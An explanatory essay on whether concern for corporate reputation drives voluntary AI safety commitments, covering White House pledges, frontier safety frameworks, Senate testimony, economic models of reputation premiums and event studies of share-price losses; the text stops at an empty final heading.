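# Corporate reputation as a driver of voluntary AI safety and responsibility norms

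## What reputation and voluntary AI norms are

Voluntary AI norms are standards of safety and responsibility that companies accept without a legal duty and expect one another to follow. They apply to companies that build AI systems and to the far larger number that use them. Examples include testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release and publishing the results. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so a good deal of AI safety there depends on companies' voluntary commitments.

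Companies make these promises for different reasons. Some founders believe in them, and some executives hope to head off stricter rules. Many companies also worry about their reputations, and some people in the industry think this worry will achieve much of what others expect from regulation.

### Reputation, audiences and norms

A company's reputation is how outsiders expect it to behave, based on what they know of its past conduct. A company can therefore keep a good reputation while hiding bad practices, and precautions that outsiders can't observe don't improve a careful company's reputation. These expectations influence outsiders' decisions, such as whether a bank buys the company's software or an engineer accepts its job offer.

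An audience is a group whose opinion of a firm can help or harm it. Customers, staff, investors, officials and the general public are all audiences, and they may disagree. In September 2024, William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee that he had resigned because he had lost faith in the company's ability to make responsible decisions on its own (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). This had no visible effect on what investors would pay, and a few weeks after the hearing they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, up from $86 billion (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*).

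A voluntary commitment is narrower than a norm. It is a specific public promise by a named firm, often to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. For example, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google introduced model cards, which describe a model's purpose and how well it performs for different groups of people. Publishing them became a norm as other companies took up the practice. In 2023, several of those companies made a voluntary commitment to the White House to publish similar reports, which allowed anyone to check whether they kept their promise.

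The state cannot punish a firm just for departing from a norm or commitment, as it can for breaking a law. Changing a single word can make a legal requirement voluntary. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), Harris, who worked at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023, described technology lobbyists who arrive late in the drafting of a bill and change every "shall" to a "may". The bill can still pass, but companies are then free to ignore it.

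Voluntary norms also differ from contracts. A customer who pays for a service with a guaranteed standard can sue if the supplier falls short, but a member of the public who reads a company's safety policy has usually bought nothing and has no agreement to enforce. In practice the boundary with law is less clear, because critics can take a company's public promises to a regulator. Miller described one attempt, in which the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about OpenAI's data practices and argued, among other things, that the company had not met its reporting commitments.

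A founder acting from conscience would pay for a safety test even if nobody could ever learn of it, while a founder concerned about reputation pays because a scandal would drive customers away. Outsiders see the same test in both cases, so the influence of reputation is hard to measure, and a company's good conduct alone doesn't show that concern for reputation produced it. Better evidence comes from cases where a company's conduct changed when the audience or the publicity did.

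### The forms that AI norms take

Published statements of principles are the oldest and loosest form of voluntary norm. Google's AI Principles of June 2018 listed broad aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and applications the company would not pursue, such as weapons. A refusal to build weapons is much easier to check than a broad aim. Honest observers can disagree about whether a company has avoided unfair bias, so few people will ever be sure that it broke its word, and the company puts little of its reputation at stake by making the promise.

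Promises to governments are usually more specific. In September 2024, for example, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the White House on measures against image-based sexual abuse online. Officials who announce a promise alongside executives also have some reason to check later whether the companies kept it, although a change of government can end that interest.

The most detailed form is the frontier safety framework. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, and its framework is a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework, and the company told Miller that a separate team tests whether people could misuse its models to cause cybersecurity, chemical, biological or nuclear harm. A framework of this type works in steps:

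- The developer names a danger, such as help with making a biological weapon.
- It decides how to measure the danger and sets a threshold beyond which the risk would be intolerable.
- It tests its models against that threshold.
- If a model would cross the threshold, the developer adds safeguards to bring the risk back down, and if the safeguards are not good enough it holds the model back.

The form is attractive because an outsider can in principle check each step, but the developer writes the thresholds, usually runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are adequate. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023, praised the idea behind the Preparedness Framework at the Senate hearing but pointed to concerns about how well the company could comply with it. She added that, according to public reports, OpenAI had reassigned the respected expert it had hired to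 run the team.

### From principles to pledges

These forms appeared roughly in order, and the newer ones have supplemented the older ones without replacing them.

- From about 2018, large technology companies, Google and Microsoft among them, published general principles for their work on AI.
- In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the promises in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, and eight more companies joined that September. The signers intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.
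- In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries agreed to publish safety frameworks. According to the UK government, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.
- On September 29, 2026, six US companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump published under the title "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83*. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump described the pact as "morally binding", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

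Governments were involved in every step after the first. Two months before the 2023 commitments, the president and vice president called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibilities, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Executives who sign a pledge after such a meeting may be thinking of customers, but they may equally be thinking of the laws that officials could pass if they refused. The pledges alone therefore do not prove that companies would have made the same promises without government involvement.

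The 2023 text also includes a clause about regulation, in which the signers presented voluntary promises as an interim step toward binding rules. More than three years later, Congress was still at an impasse and the president opposed federal legislation, so the companies signed another voluntary pact.

### The case for reputation, and a case against it

In SiliconANGLE's *Corporate reputation trumps Trump when it comes to AI safety* (November 30, 2024), Emre Kazim argued for relying on companies' self-interest. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and people kept asking Kazim what would happen if the new administration backed away from AI safety. He was optimistic that companies adopting AI to outperform their competitors would also protect their brands through AI governance, the internal rules and checks that a company applies to its AI systems. He expected market forces,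 competition and public opinion to make such governance a business necessity, regardless of presidential policy.

Kazim argued that a brand is among a company's most valuable assets, and that a serious mistake with AI, such as a trading algorithm that runs out of control or a breach of users' privacy, destroys trust and then profit. Customers "will not be forgiving" if a company puts them or their data at risk, while good governance wins loyalty and sets a company apart from its rivals. Kazim named Unilever, the consumer goods company, and MAPFRE, a Spanish insurer, as firms that had made AI governance a priority long before any regulation demanded it. Kazim wrote that official oversight should provide guardrails, but argued that reputation would move companies first and fastest.

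Kazim is co-founder and co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software. Holistic AI gains if companies believe the argument, though the business also puts Kazim in regular contact with the kind of company the article describes. The larger weakness is that the argument depends on comparing what an AI scandal costs a company with what governance costs, and the article gives no figures for either.

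Its two named examples, Unilever and MAPFRE, use AI in ordinary business, which also limits how widely it applies. When an insurer's software wrongly refuses claims, angry customers know whom to blame and can switch insurers. But the gravest dangers from a frontier model could fall on people who never bought anything from its developer. Kazim also lists incentives other than reputation, such as smoother deployment and less wasted investment. A company might tighten its controls for those reasons even if no outsider were watching.

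Harris had put the opposite view to the Senate subcommittee two months earlier, on September 17, 2024. "Voluntary self-regulation is a myth," Harris said, and gave an example from inside Facebook. In 2018 the company tried to make time on its platforms "time well spent" by showing fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok filled the gap, and by 2024 Facebook and Instagram were trying to win back users with Reels, which relied on much the same kind of video that the policy had tried to reduce. Harris concluded that when one company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one fills the void. Harris called the 2023 White House commitments positive steps but not enough.

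Under questioning, Harris said that a story circulates in at least two of the biggest technology companies. In it, regulators are a bear chasing the companies. The bear eats the slowest runner, so each company only needs to stay ahead of whoever is doing worst. If executives think this way, reputation sets a very low standard. A company can spend just enough on safety to look better than its worst rival, and if every company cuts back together, their relative positions stay the same.

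Harris had a stake in the question too. He had helped draft two California bills on deepfakes and had made binding AI regulation a personal priority since leaving Meta. His main example is a single case from social media, which cannot show how much of TikTok's growth came from Facebook's change of policy. His later remarks about TikTok also complicate the example. When asked whether every company was shrinking its trust and safety teams, which handle abuse and harmful content, Harris said he had seen one company, TikTok, make strides in the other direction, and that it had hired many of the people its competitors let go.

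Kazim and Harris both expect companies to follow their own interest, and both treat competition as the strongest force acting on them. But Kazim expects competition to reward careful companies, while Harris expects it to reward careless ones. The outcome probably depends largely on how a precaution affects the product. Facebook's policy took away something that many users enjoyed, so they went where they could still get it. A bank that buys an AI system wants its data kept private, so the precaution is part of what it pays for. Many of the safety measures that frontier developers promise fit neither case. A month of testing for biological risks, for example, delays a product without making it noticeably better or worse for the user.

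### What the claim requires

For brand protection to drive AI safety as Kazim expects, five things have to happen.

1. Outsiders see what the company does. Saunders testified that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI employees could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, GPT-4 included, while OpenAI publicly claimed to take security seriously. Customers could not react to a weakness they had never heard of.

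2. Audiences react, and they aim at the right company. Disapproval costs a firm little until somebody cancels a contract, resigns, sells shares or opens an inquiry. Toner told the senators of surveys in which people were less likely to use a product if its description mentioned AI. A reaction like that hurts careful and careless firms alike.

3. The loss exceeds the cost of safety. A company that skips a precaution may never suffer for it, so its managers will discount the damage by the chance that anyone finds out. The cost of delaying a launch is immediate and far more certain. Toner cited reports that Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board that it had set up with OpenAI.

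4. Other firms follow. One developer's caution does nothing about the models that its rivals release. They have to copy the conduct as well as sign the pledge, and a signature is much the cheaper of the two.

5. Competition does not undo the result. The firms that take precautions have to be able to keep taking them while a rival goes without. Toner had heard from people at several AI companies who doubted that they could, and who wanted guardrails imposed from outside so that market pressure would not be the only thing deciding how fast they moved.

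## How fear of losing trust can pay for safety

More than forty years ago, economists worked out how to compare the value of lost trust with the cost of a precaution. They had goods such as hamburgers and washing machines in mind, but their reasoning also applies to AI because buyers usually can't tell how safe an AI system is before they buy it.

### Why trust earns a premium

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises. They assumed that managers care only about wealth. In their model, buyers can't judge quality above some minimum until they have used the product. But if a seller cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next round of purchases and never again buys anything from that seller that they would have to take on trust.

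Even the threat of losing customers fails to deter a seller from cutting quality if competition has pushed the price down to cost. A seller that only breaks even on good products loses nothing when its customers leave, so it makes more by selling a shoddy product once at the full price. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality. Good products then disappear from the market, although customers want them and firms know how to make them.

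A price above cost gives a seller a reason not to cheat, because it loses the profit on all its future sales if buyers catch it. If the margin is large enough, that loss is bigger than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler called the extra payment "protection money". New firms can't win customers by charging less, because buyers take a low price as a sign that the seller will cheat. Firms compete instead by spending on things that would be worthless without their good name, such as advertising or an expensive sign. This spending works like collateral, since a firm caught cheating loses what it spent.

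In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), Shapiro worked out how large the premium has to be. In an earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), the price of a good product must equal its cost plus the interest rate times the amount the firm would save by making the worst product allowed. If a good product costs $100 to make, the worst one costs $60 and the interest rate is 10%, the price is $104. A firm that cheats makes $44 once, while an honest firm makes $4 now and in every later period. At 10% interest, the honest firm's profits are also worth $44, so it has no reason to cheat.

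A new firm has no reputation, so in its first period it has to sell the $100 product for $60. The later premiums only pay back that $40 loss. A good reputation is therefore an investment, and the profit from it is a normal return.

### When a firm will pay for safety

The same reasoning can show how much a firm will spend on a safety measure that outsiders can't see directly. A simplified version needs four quantities:

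- c is the yearly cost of the safety measure.
- q is the chance that outsiders detect it if the firm skips the measure for a year.
- m is the yearly profit of a trusted firm after it has paid c.
- δ (delta) is the weight the firm puts on next year's profit compared with this year's. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 10 next year counts as 9 today.

The calculation also assumes that a caught firm loses all later trusted profit. A firm that always pays for safety earns m every year, and the value of that today is m + δm + δ²m and so on, which adds up to m/(1−δ). A firm that skips safety this year saves c, so it earns m + c. With probability 1−q nobody notices and it keeps its trusted future, which is worth δm/(1−δ). With probability q it gets nothing more. Paying for safety is at least as profitable as skipping it when

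m/(1−δ) ≥ m + c + (1−q)δm/(1−δ),

which simplifies to

**c ≤ qδm/(1−δ).**

The right-hand side is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the present value of all trusted profit from next year on. The same condition applies to a firm that plans to skip safety every year until somebody notices.

Suppose that m is 10.

| Chance of detection (q) | Weight on next year (δ) | Value of future trusted profit | Most the firm will pay for safety each year |
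|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 90 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 |

The first firm will spend nearly as much on safety as it keeps in profit, even though it has only a one in ten chance of getting caught, because getting caught would lose it many years of income. The other two care just as much about their reputations, but one is less likely to get caught and the other expects less from the future.

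Shapiro's working paper includes a similar adjustment for imperfect detection. If buyers notice a drop in quality only half the time, the premium has to be twice as large. Shapiro gives a product's safety features as an example of something buyers may fail to detect even after purchase.

The assumption that a caught firm loses everything is too strong. *Governance, Reputation, Crises and Recovery* (Noe, Rebello and Rietz, 2026) lists companies that fared very differently after scandals. Theranos, which made false claims about its medical testing ability, closed, and the airbag maker Takata went bankrupt. But Siemens recovered from a corruption scandal and Mattel from selling toys with lead paint, and both later appeared in a ranking of the world's 100 most reputable companies. If a firm expects to keep half of its trusted profit after a scandal, the most it will pay for safety also falls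 by half, from 9 to 4.5 in the first example.

Noe and colleagues built a model in which a caught firm can try to reform, and then had students play the firms and customers in a laboratory. In the model, the chance to reform always weakened a firm's incentive to behave well before it was caught. The students playing firms also cheated more when reform was possible. In the model, the effect was smaller when owners had hired a professional manager, because a manager who loses the job over a scandal gains nothing from the company's recovery.

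### Applying the condition to AI companies

**Trusted profit.** The condition depends on customers rewarding safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes one way this could work. A company that builds its product on another firm's AI model bears some of the cost when the model misbehaves, so it will pay a higher access fee for a safer model. The higher fee gives the provider a reason to invest in safety.

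Buyers can reward safety only if they know which model is safer. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), outsiders mostly can't tell, because careful and careless companies describe their products in the same marketing language. Buyers then discount everyone's claims equally, and a firm that pays for safety teams and testing can't charge extra for them. The economist George Akerlof called this a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car. If AI is such a market, it offers little reward for safety, and a firm has little to lose by cutting back.

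A firm that cares about its reputation will spend more on preventing failures that are easy to see than on preventing hidden ones, even if the hidden ones are far more dangerous. A chatbot that insults a customer can be in the news within hours. But customers could not see the weak access controls that Saunders described at OpenAI, and a company can skip a test for biological risks without changing anything that its users notice.

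Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, described reputation as an incentive for safety research. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, concerned better ways to train models with human feedback. Delaney and colleagues judged that some of these methods protected a company's reputation because they already made chatbots less likely to offend people. Other methods, meant for future systems too capable for people to supervise easily, brought less reputational benefit. The companies published no papers on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. It isn't possible to tell from these counts how much reputation motivated the research, because training with human feedback also makes a product more useful.

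**Delay.** The condition assumes that a firm starts losing profit the year after it skips a precaution. If the damage takes five years longer to come to light, the first firm in the table will pay only about 5.3 instead of 9, and the firm with a δ of 0.5 will pay about 0.03. The managers who made the decision may also have left by then. In an earlier article, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) concluded that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards good quality after a lag.

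Reputation is also harder to rely on when a danger can strike only once. People learn which airlines are careful from many flights and a few accidents. If the worst failure of an AI system happened once and was catastrophic, customers would have no earlier failures of that kind to learn from. Reputation could still work through warning signs, such as failed tests or near misses, but only if outsiders heard about them.

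A company that may not exist next year has less reason to protect its reputation. At an interest rate of 10%, a weight on the future (δ) of 0.5 describes a firm with a 55% chance of surviving each year, which could fit a start-up that needs new funding every few months. Klein and Leffler pointed out that the problem is worse if buyers know exactly when a firm will close than if they know only that it might. The firm will cheat in its last period, so buyers won't trust it then. That leaves it no future trust to protect in the period before, so it will cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

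Growth has the opposite effect. Klein and Leffler noted that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because most of its profit is still to come. If the firm with a δ of 0.5 expected its profit to grow by 50% a year, it would pay 3 for safety instead of 1. Many AI companies are both growing quickly and at risk of failing, so we can't tell from their youth alone how much they will protect their reputations.

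A firm can't lose more than it is worth, however large the harm it causes. In the first example, all of its future trusted profit is worth 90. Suppose that skipping a precaution that costs 5 adds a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost other people 10,000. The expected harm is 100 a year, so the precaution is clearly worth having. But the firm expects to lose only 1% of 90, or 0.9, so it won't pay for the precaution. Its expected loss would be the same if the disaster were ten times worse.

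The people harmed may also have no connection with the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made with an AI system without the consent of the person shown. The developer's customer is the person who made the image, not the victim, so the victim's anger affects the developer's profit only if other customers, staff or officials share it. The report adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread across many people, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source.

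### The media as a "soft regulator"

Klein and Leffler assumed that news of cheating reaches every buyer at no cost. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues instead modeled users who learn about companies from the media, where good reporting costs money.

In each round, one AI company meets one user. The company chooses whether to make its product safe, which costs extra, and the user decides whether to adopt it. In most of the examples, the company earns 0.4 if the user adopts the product. The user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing or follow one of two kinds of media. Good media investigates companies and judges them correctly 90% of the time, but the user has to pay for it. Bad media is free but no more accurate than a coin flip. Over many rounds,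 companies and users copy whichever strategies have earned the most.

Accurate reporting matters because it lets safe companies sell more often than unsafe ones. If every user follows good media, a safe company makes a sale 90% of the time and earns an average of 0.36, minus the cost of safety. An unsafe company makes a sale only when the media is wrong, and earns an average of 0.04, so safety is worth paying for if it costs less than 0.32. If users follow bad media or adopt everything, safe and unsafe companies sell equally often, so a company gains nothing by paying for safety.

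When reporting was 90% accurate, safe development survived in the simulations if safety cost less than about 0.25 and good media cost less than about 0.35. If either cost was higher, reporting had to be more accurate for safe development to survive.

Even then, good behavior didn't last. Once most companies were safe, users had no reason to keep paying for news, so they stopped and adopted AI from any company. Unsafe companies took advantage of them until good media became worth paying for again. This cycle suggests that a good safety record may not sustain itself, because a long period without scandals also gives the public less reason to watch companies closely.

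The outcome also depended on the starting point. In one pair of simulations, the population went through these cycles indefinitely when half the companies began safe. When only 45% began safe, it collapsed until every company was unsafe and no user adopted anything. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% of them led to this collapse. In a separate version with 100 users and 50 companies, some of which occasionally changed strategy at random, the population could recover from the collapse.

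Publicity has changed companies' conduct before. In 2019 *The Guardian* reported that Apple's contractors were listening to recordings from Siri, its voice assistant, and Apple apologized and began asking users for permission. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticizing the company, and OpenAI removed the clauses. These remedies probably cost little compared with the companies' revenue, so the cases don't show that bad press could make a developer delay a major model for months.

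The model covers only harm to the person using the product. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say that harms to wider society would need a substantially different model. They also left out media bias, and each user in the model follows only one source.

### Trusting or checking

Users can also check a product for themselves, for example by verifying a chatbot's answers or reading an outside audit. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) define trust as checking less often. In their model, users deal with the same developer ten times, and each check slightly reduces a user's payoff. Some users always adopt and some never do. Others check every time and stop using a product that proves unsafe. A fourth group checks until it has seen three safe rounds in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. A fifth group instead checks less often once it has seen three unsafe rounds.

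The model had three stable long-run outcomes. In the best one, developers make safe products and everyone adopts them. In another, developers make unsafe products and nobody adopts them. In the third, people adopt unsafe products, which can happen if even those are of some use to them.

This model doesn't isolate the effect of reputation, because unsafe developers also face a penalty, such as a fine. The best outcome is stable only if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety. Once everybody trusts the developers completely, nobody checks on them, so only the penalty deters cheating.

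In some of the simulations, the penalty was only 0.1 while safety cost 0.5, so developers' main reason to be safe was the risk of losing users. When checking cost little, developers quickly became safe. A developer earned 4 from each round of adoption, and a user who checked would leave after one bad round, so a developer who cheated gave up the other nine rounds. When checking cost 0.5, developers swung between safe and unsafe behavior. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and adoption collapsed.

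In another version, the simulated users learned by trial and error and kept experimenting, and safe behavior persisted at higher checking costs. A few users still checked, which was enough to make cheating unprofitable. This is encouraging for AI, because most users will never test a model for dangerous abilities. A few capable checkers could protect everyone else if other users hear what they find and act on it.

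### How reputations become distorted

Both models treat information as something that users can buy at a known price and accuracy. The law professor Yonathan Arbel thinks this information is much less reliable than economists usually assume. In *Reputation Failure* (2019), he criticized Klein and Leffler for assuming that consumers share what they know without spending time or money. Writing a review takes time, and nearly all the benefit goes to strangers. Economists would call reviews a public good, and people tend to write too few of them.

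Arbel described three distortions that follow:

- **Sluggishness.** Reputations form slowly because most customers never report their experiences.
- **Regression to the extreme.** People are more likely to share very good or very bad experiences, so the ordinary ones go missing.
- **Integrity bias.** Some reports are untrue, because people want to look good or because somebody paid them.

More reviews don't necessarily solve the problem, since a large sample can be just as biased as a small one. Arbel cited a comparison of online ratings with scores from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. The average correlation was only 0.18, and about a third of the correlations were negative, meaning that products with better customer ratings tended to do worse in the tests.

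Arbel was writing about consumer goods, but the same distortions are easy to find in AI. In May 2024, Google's search engine suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, and the story spread around the world because it was funny. Readers could learn very little from it about whether Google's models were dangerous. News of a dull but serious weakness, such as poor security for a model's files, would be much less likely to spread. Arbel also noted that firms punish people for negative feedback, and the OpenAI contract clauses would have had a similar effect on the people who knew the company best.

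Arbel proposes "Reputation-by-Regulation", which would use the law to improve the information customers have. The law could set standards for review platforms, support professional testers, punish fake reviews, reward people for contributing, and limit the risks of speaking up, such as a lawsuit from the company. Customers would still choose for themselves. In the example above, raising the chance of detection from 0.02 to 0.1 increases what a firm will pay for safety from 1.8 to 9, without any change in its profits or values.

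Some evidence from online markets supports this approach. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that seller reputations on eBay were biased. They built their own measure of seller quality, which buyers couldn't see, and found benefits from giving better sellers priority in a controlled experiment. But eBay has records of a huge number of ordinary sales, and nobody has comparable records for rare AI disasters.

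For AI, outside experts could supply some of the missing information. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* proposes independent certification, so that a careful company could prove its claims and charge more as a result. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that insurers could play a similar role, because an insurer that covers a developer stands to lose money if the developer is unsafe. Start-ups such as Armilla AI and established companies such as Munich Re already sell insurance for AI, but it is too early to tell whether this makes developers more careful.

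Shapiro's theory also suggests that legal minimum standards can help reputation work. In the earlier example, a good product cost $100 to make, the worst one allowed cost $60, and the good one had to sell for $104. If the law banned products that cost less than $80 to make, a cheating firm would save only $20, and the price of the good product could fall to $102. Customers who wanted the cheapest product would lose out, but those who wanted a good one would pay less to buy it from a seller they could trust.

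## Who rewards or punishes AI companies, and how much

Any model of reputation depends on an assumption about how much a firm loses when outsiders catch it misbehaving. Economists have measured this loss in older industries, mostly by comparing the fall in a firm's share price after a scandal with the legal penalties that followed. The loss varies widely, and much of the variation seems to depend on whom the firm harmed.

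### Fraud and pollution

A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn. If its market value falls by more than the likely fines and settlements, the rest of the loss may be due to a damaged reputation, which investors expect will lead customers to buy less and lenders to charge more.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied this method to the 585 firms that US authorities pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm, but the firms lost an average of 38% of their market value as the news came out. Karpoff and colleagues attributed 24.5% of this loss to the correction of share prices that false accounts had inflated and 8.8% to expected legal penalties, and counted the remaining 66.6% as lost reputation. In these proportions, a firm worth $1 billion that suffered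 the average loss would lose about $253 million to reputational damage.

The result for pollution was very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which left little or nothing to attribute to reputation. The asset manager Mirova gives the underlying figures in a summary with the same title. The sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% over two days when the press first reported an allegation, and by 1.58% when it reported formal charges. Shareholders lost more when the eventual fine was larger, but the type of environmental harm made no clear difference. When cases that first came to light at settlement were excluded, about a fifth of the loss appeared to be reputational, but the estimate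 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The usual explanation is that fraud hurts people who do business with the firm. A bank that lent money based on false accounts can charge more next time or refuse to lend, but people downstream from a polluting factory may never have bought anything from it, so they have no business to take away. The fraud data offer some support, since reputational losses were larger at firms that relied more on promises no court would enforce, as Klein and Leffler would predict.

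However, the comparison is imperfect because fraud also shows that managers lied about money, which would alarm shareholders whoever the victims were. In addition, the figure for lost reputation is what remains after subtracting the other costs, so it includes any error in estimating them.

Later research supports the result for pollution, though. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with the original data and then with newer cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the reputational penalty was still statistically insignificant on average. *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations* (Engelen, 2025) also found no stock market effect when companies were accused of human rights violations. It also tested whether the effect varied with media coverage, social media attention and the involvement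 of campaign groups, so a lack of publicity probably doesn't explain why harm to outsiders costs firms so little.

If AI follows the same pattern, a company should expect a heavy reputational loss when its software gives paying customers wrong answers, but a much smaller one when its model helps a stranger commit a crime, unless the law makes it pay.

### What investors can see

Investors can sell a company's shares, refuse to fund it or demand a higher return for the risk. They can use this power against unsafe AI only if they know about the problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The filings covered failures of AI systems far more often than harms to society, and disclosure caught up with the incidents only where someone could hold the company to account. It is unclear whether disclosing the missing incidents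 would have affected share prices.

Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has required companies to report serious cyber incidents within four days. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar requirement for serious AI failures.

Researchers use event studies to measure how investors react to news about a company. They estimate how closely the company's shares usually follow its industry and the wider market, then predict how the shares would have moved that day without the news. The difference between the actual movement and the prediction is called the abnormal return.

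This method can go wrong when one company's news affects its whole industry, a problem that Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) discuss in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*. Suppose an AI company's shares fall by 5% after a failure, and its industry's index falls by 2% because investors suspect rival systems have the same fault. If the shares normally move one for one with the index, the calculated effect of the failure is only 3%.

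*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), the largest of the AI event studies, examined only 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced firm value. The falls were larger for small firms and for more recent failures. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and then fairness. This order roughly fits the pattern from fraud and pollution, because an inaccurate service hurts the customer using it, while an unfair hiring tool mostly hurts applicants, who are not the vendor's customers. Each category probably mixes different kinds of victim, so the fit is only suggestive.

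*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss of 21.04% after AI incidents. The sample was only five US companies, so one company's collapse could account for most of the average. The affected companies also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than companies without incidents, and may already have been in trouble. The rest of the financial industry lost only 0.13% over three days.

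### Punishment before a scandal

Investors may also punish careless companies before anything goes wrong. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) studied US share prices around the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The release made both the promise and the dangers of AI much more obvious to investors. The study left out technology firms, so its results concern companies that use AI.

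Their model gives each company a level of AI use, z, and a quality of risk management, s, both between 0 and 1. The chance of a damaging event is

**p = p₀ + ηz(1 − s)²,**

where p₀ is the risk that every company faces and η (eta) sets how much careless use of AI adds to it. The squared term means that the first improvements matter most. A company that raises s from 0 to 0.5 removes three quarters of the added risk, and going from 0.5 to 1 removes only the last quarter.

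A higher chance of disaster lowers expected profit. It also makes investors demand a higher return, which reduces the company's value further. A company expected to earn $10 million a year indefinitely is worth $100 million if investors require a 10% return. If they require 11%, the same expected profits are worth about $91 million.

Ceccarelli and Wang measured the quality of companies' risk management by their environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from before the release. Over about two weeks, the worst-rated fifth of companies had an abnormal return of −2.9%, and the best-rated fifth gained about 1%. The effect was stronger among companies with more exposure to AI and was closely connected to ratings for privacy and data security. Prices of options, which investors can use to insure against a crash, also suggested greater concern about the badly rated companies. But above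 the bottom fifth, a better rating made little difference.

The returns that followed are harder to interpret. During 2023 and 2024, buying the badly rated companies and betting against the well-rated ones gained about 55% among companies with high exposure to AI. Ceccarelli and Wang think this gain was a reward for accepting more risk, in which case careless companies did pay more for their capital. But investors may have overreacted to ChatGPT and then corrected the mistake, which would make the punishment short-lived. ESG ratings also cover far more than AI, so the study shows a reaction to companies' general habits and not to any particular AI safeguard.

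None of this evidence shows how investors treat the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares as of September 2026, and Google and Microsoft have so many other businesses that only a very large AI failure would visibly move their share prices.

### What customers and staff can see

Consumers see a chatbot's answers and whatever reaches the news. They can cancel a subscription or delete an app in seconds, but each is worth only a few dollars a month to the company, so they need to act in large numbers to affect it. A story usually has to be simple to prompt that many people to act.

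People may also blame the wrong company. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports experiments in which people who read about an algorithm's mistake in a government service became more likely to expect failure from a different algorithm. Reading about a human official's mistake lowered expectations of other officials less, apparently because people think AI systems are more alike than humans are. The experiments measured opinions, not how many customers would leave a careful company after a careless one failed.

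Business customers can learn more about a model by testing it on their own work and asking for security documents. They can also negotiate contract terms, and a single customer may be worth millions of dollars. But leaving can be hard once they have built their own products on the model.

Staff can see the most, including safety tests that a company never publishes. They can resign, speak publicly or refuse to do certain work, as some Google employees did in 2018 over a Pentagon project. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, so a threat to leave can be serious. But staff often hold shares in their employer, and they can lose their jobs for speaking out. There is much less data on how staff react than on share prices or app downloads.

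### Anthropic and the Pentagon

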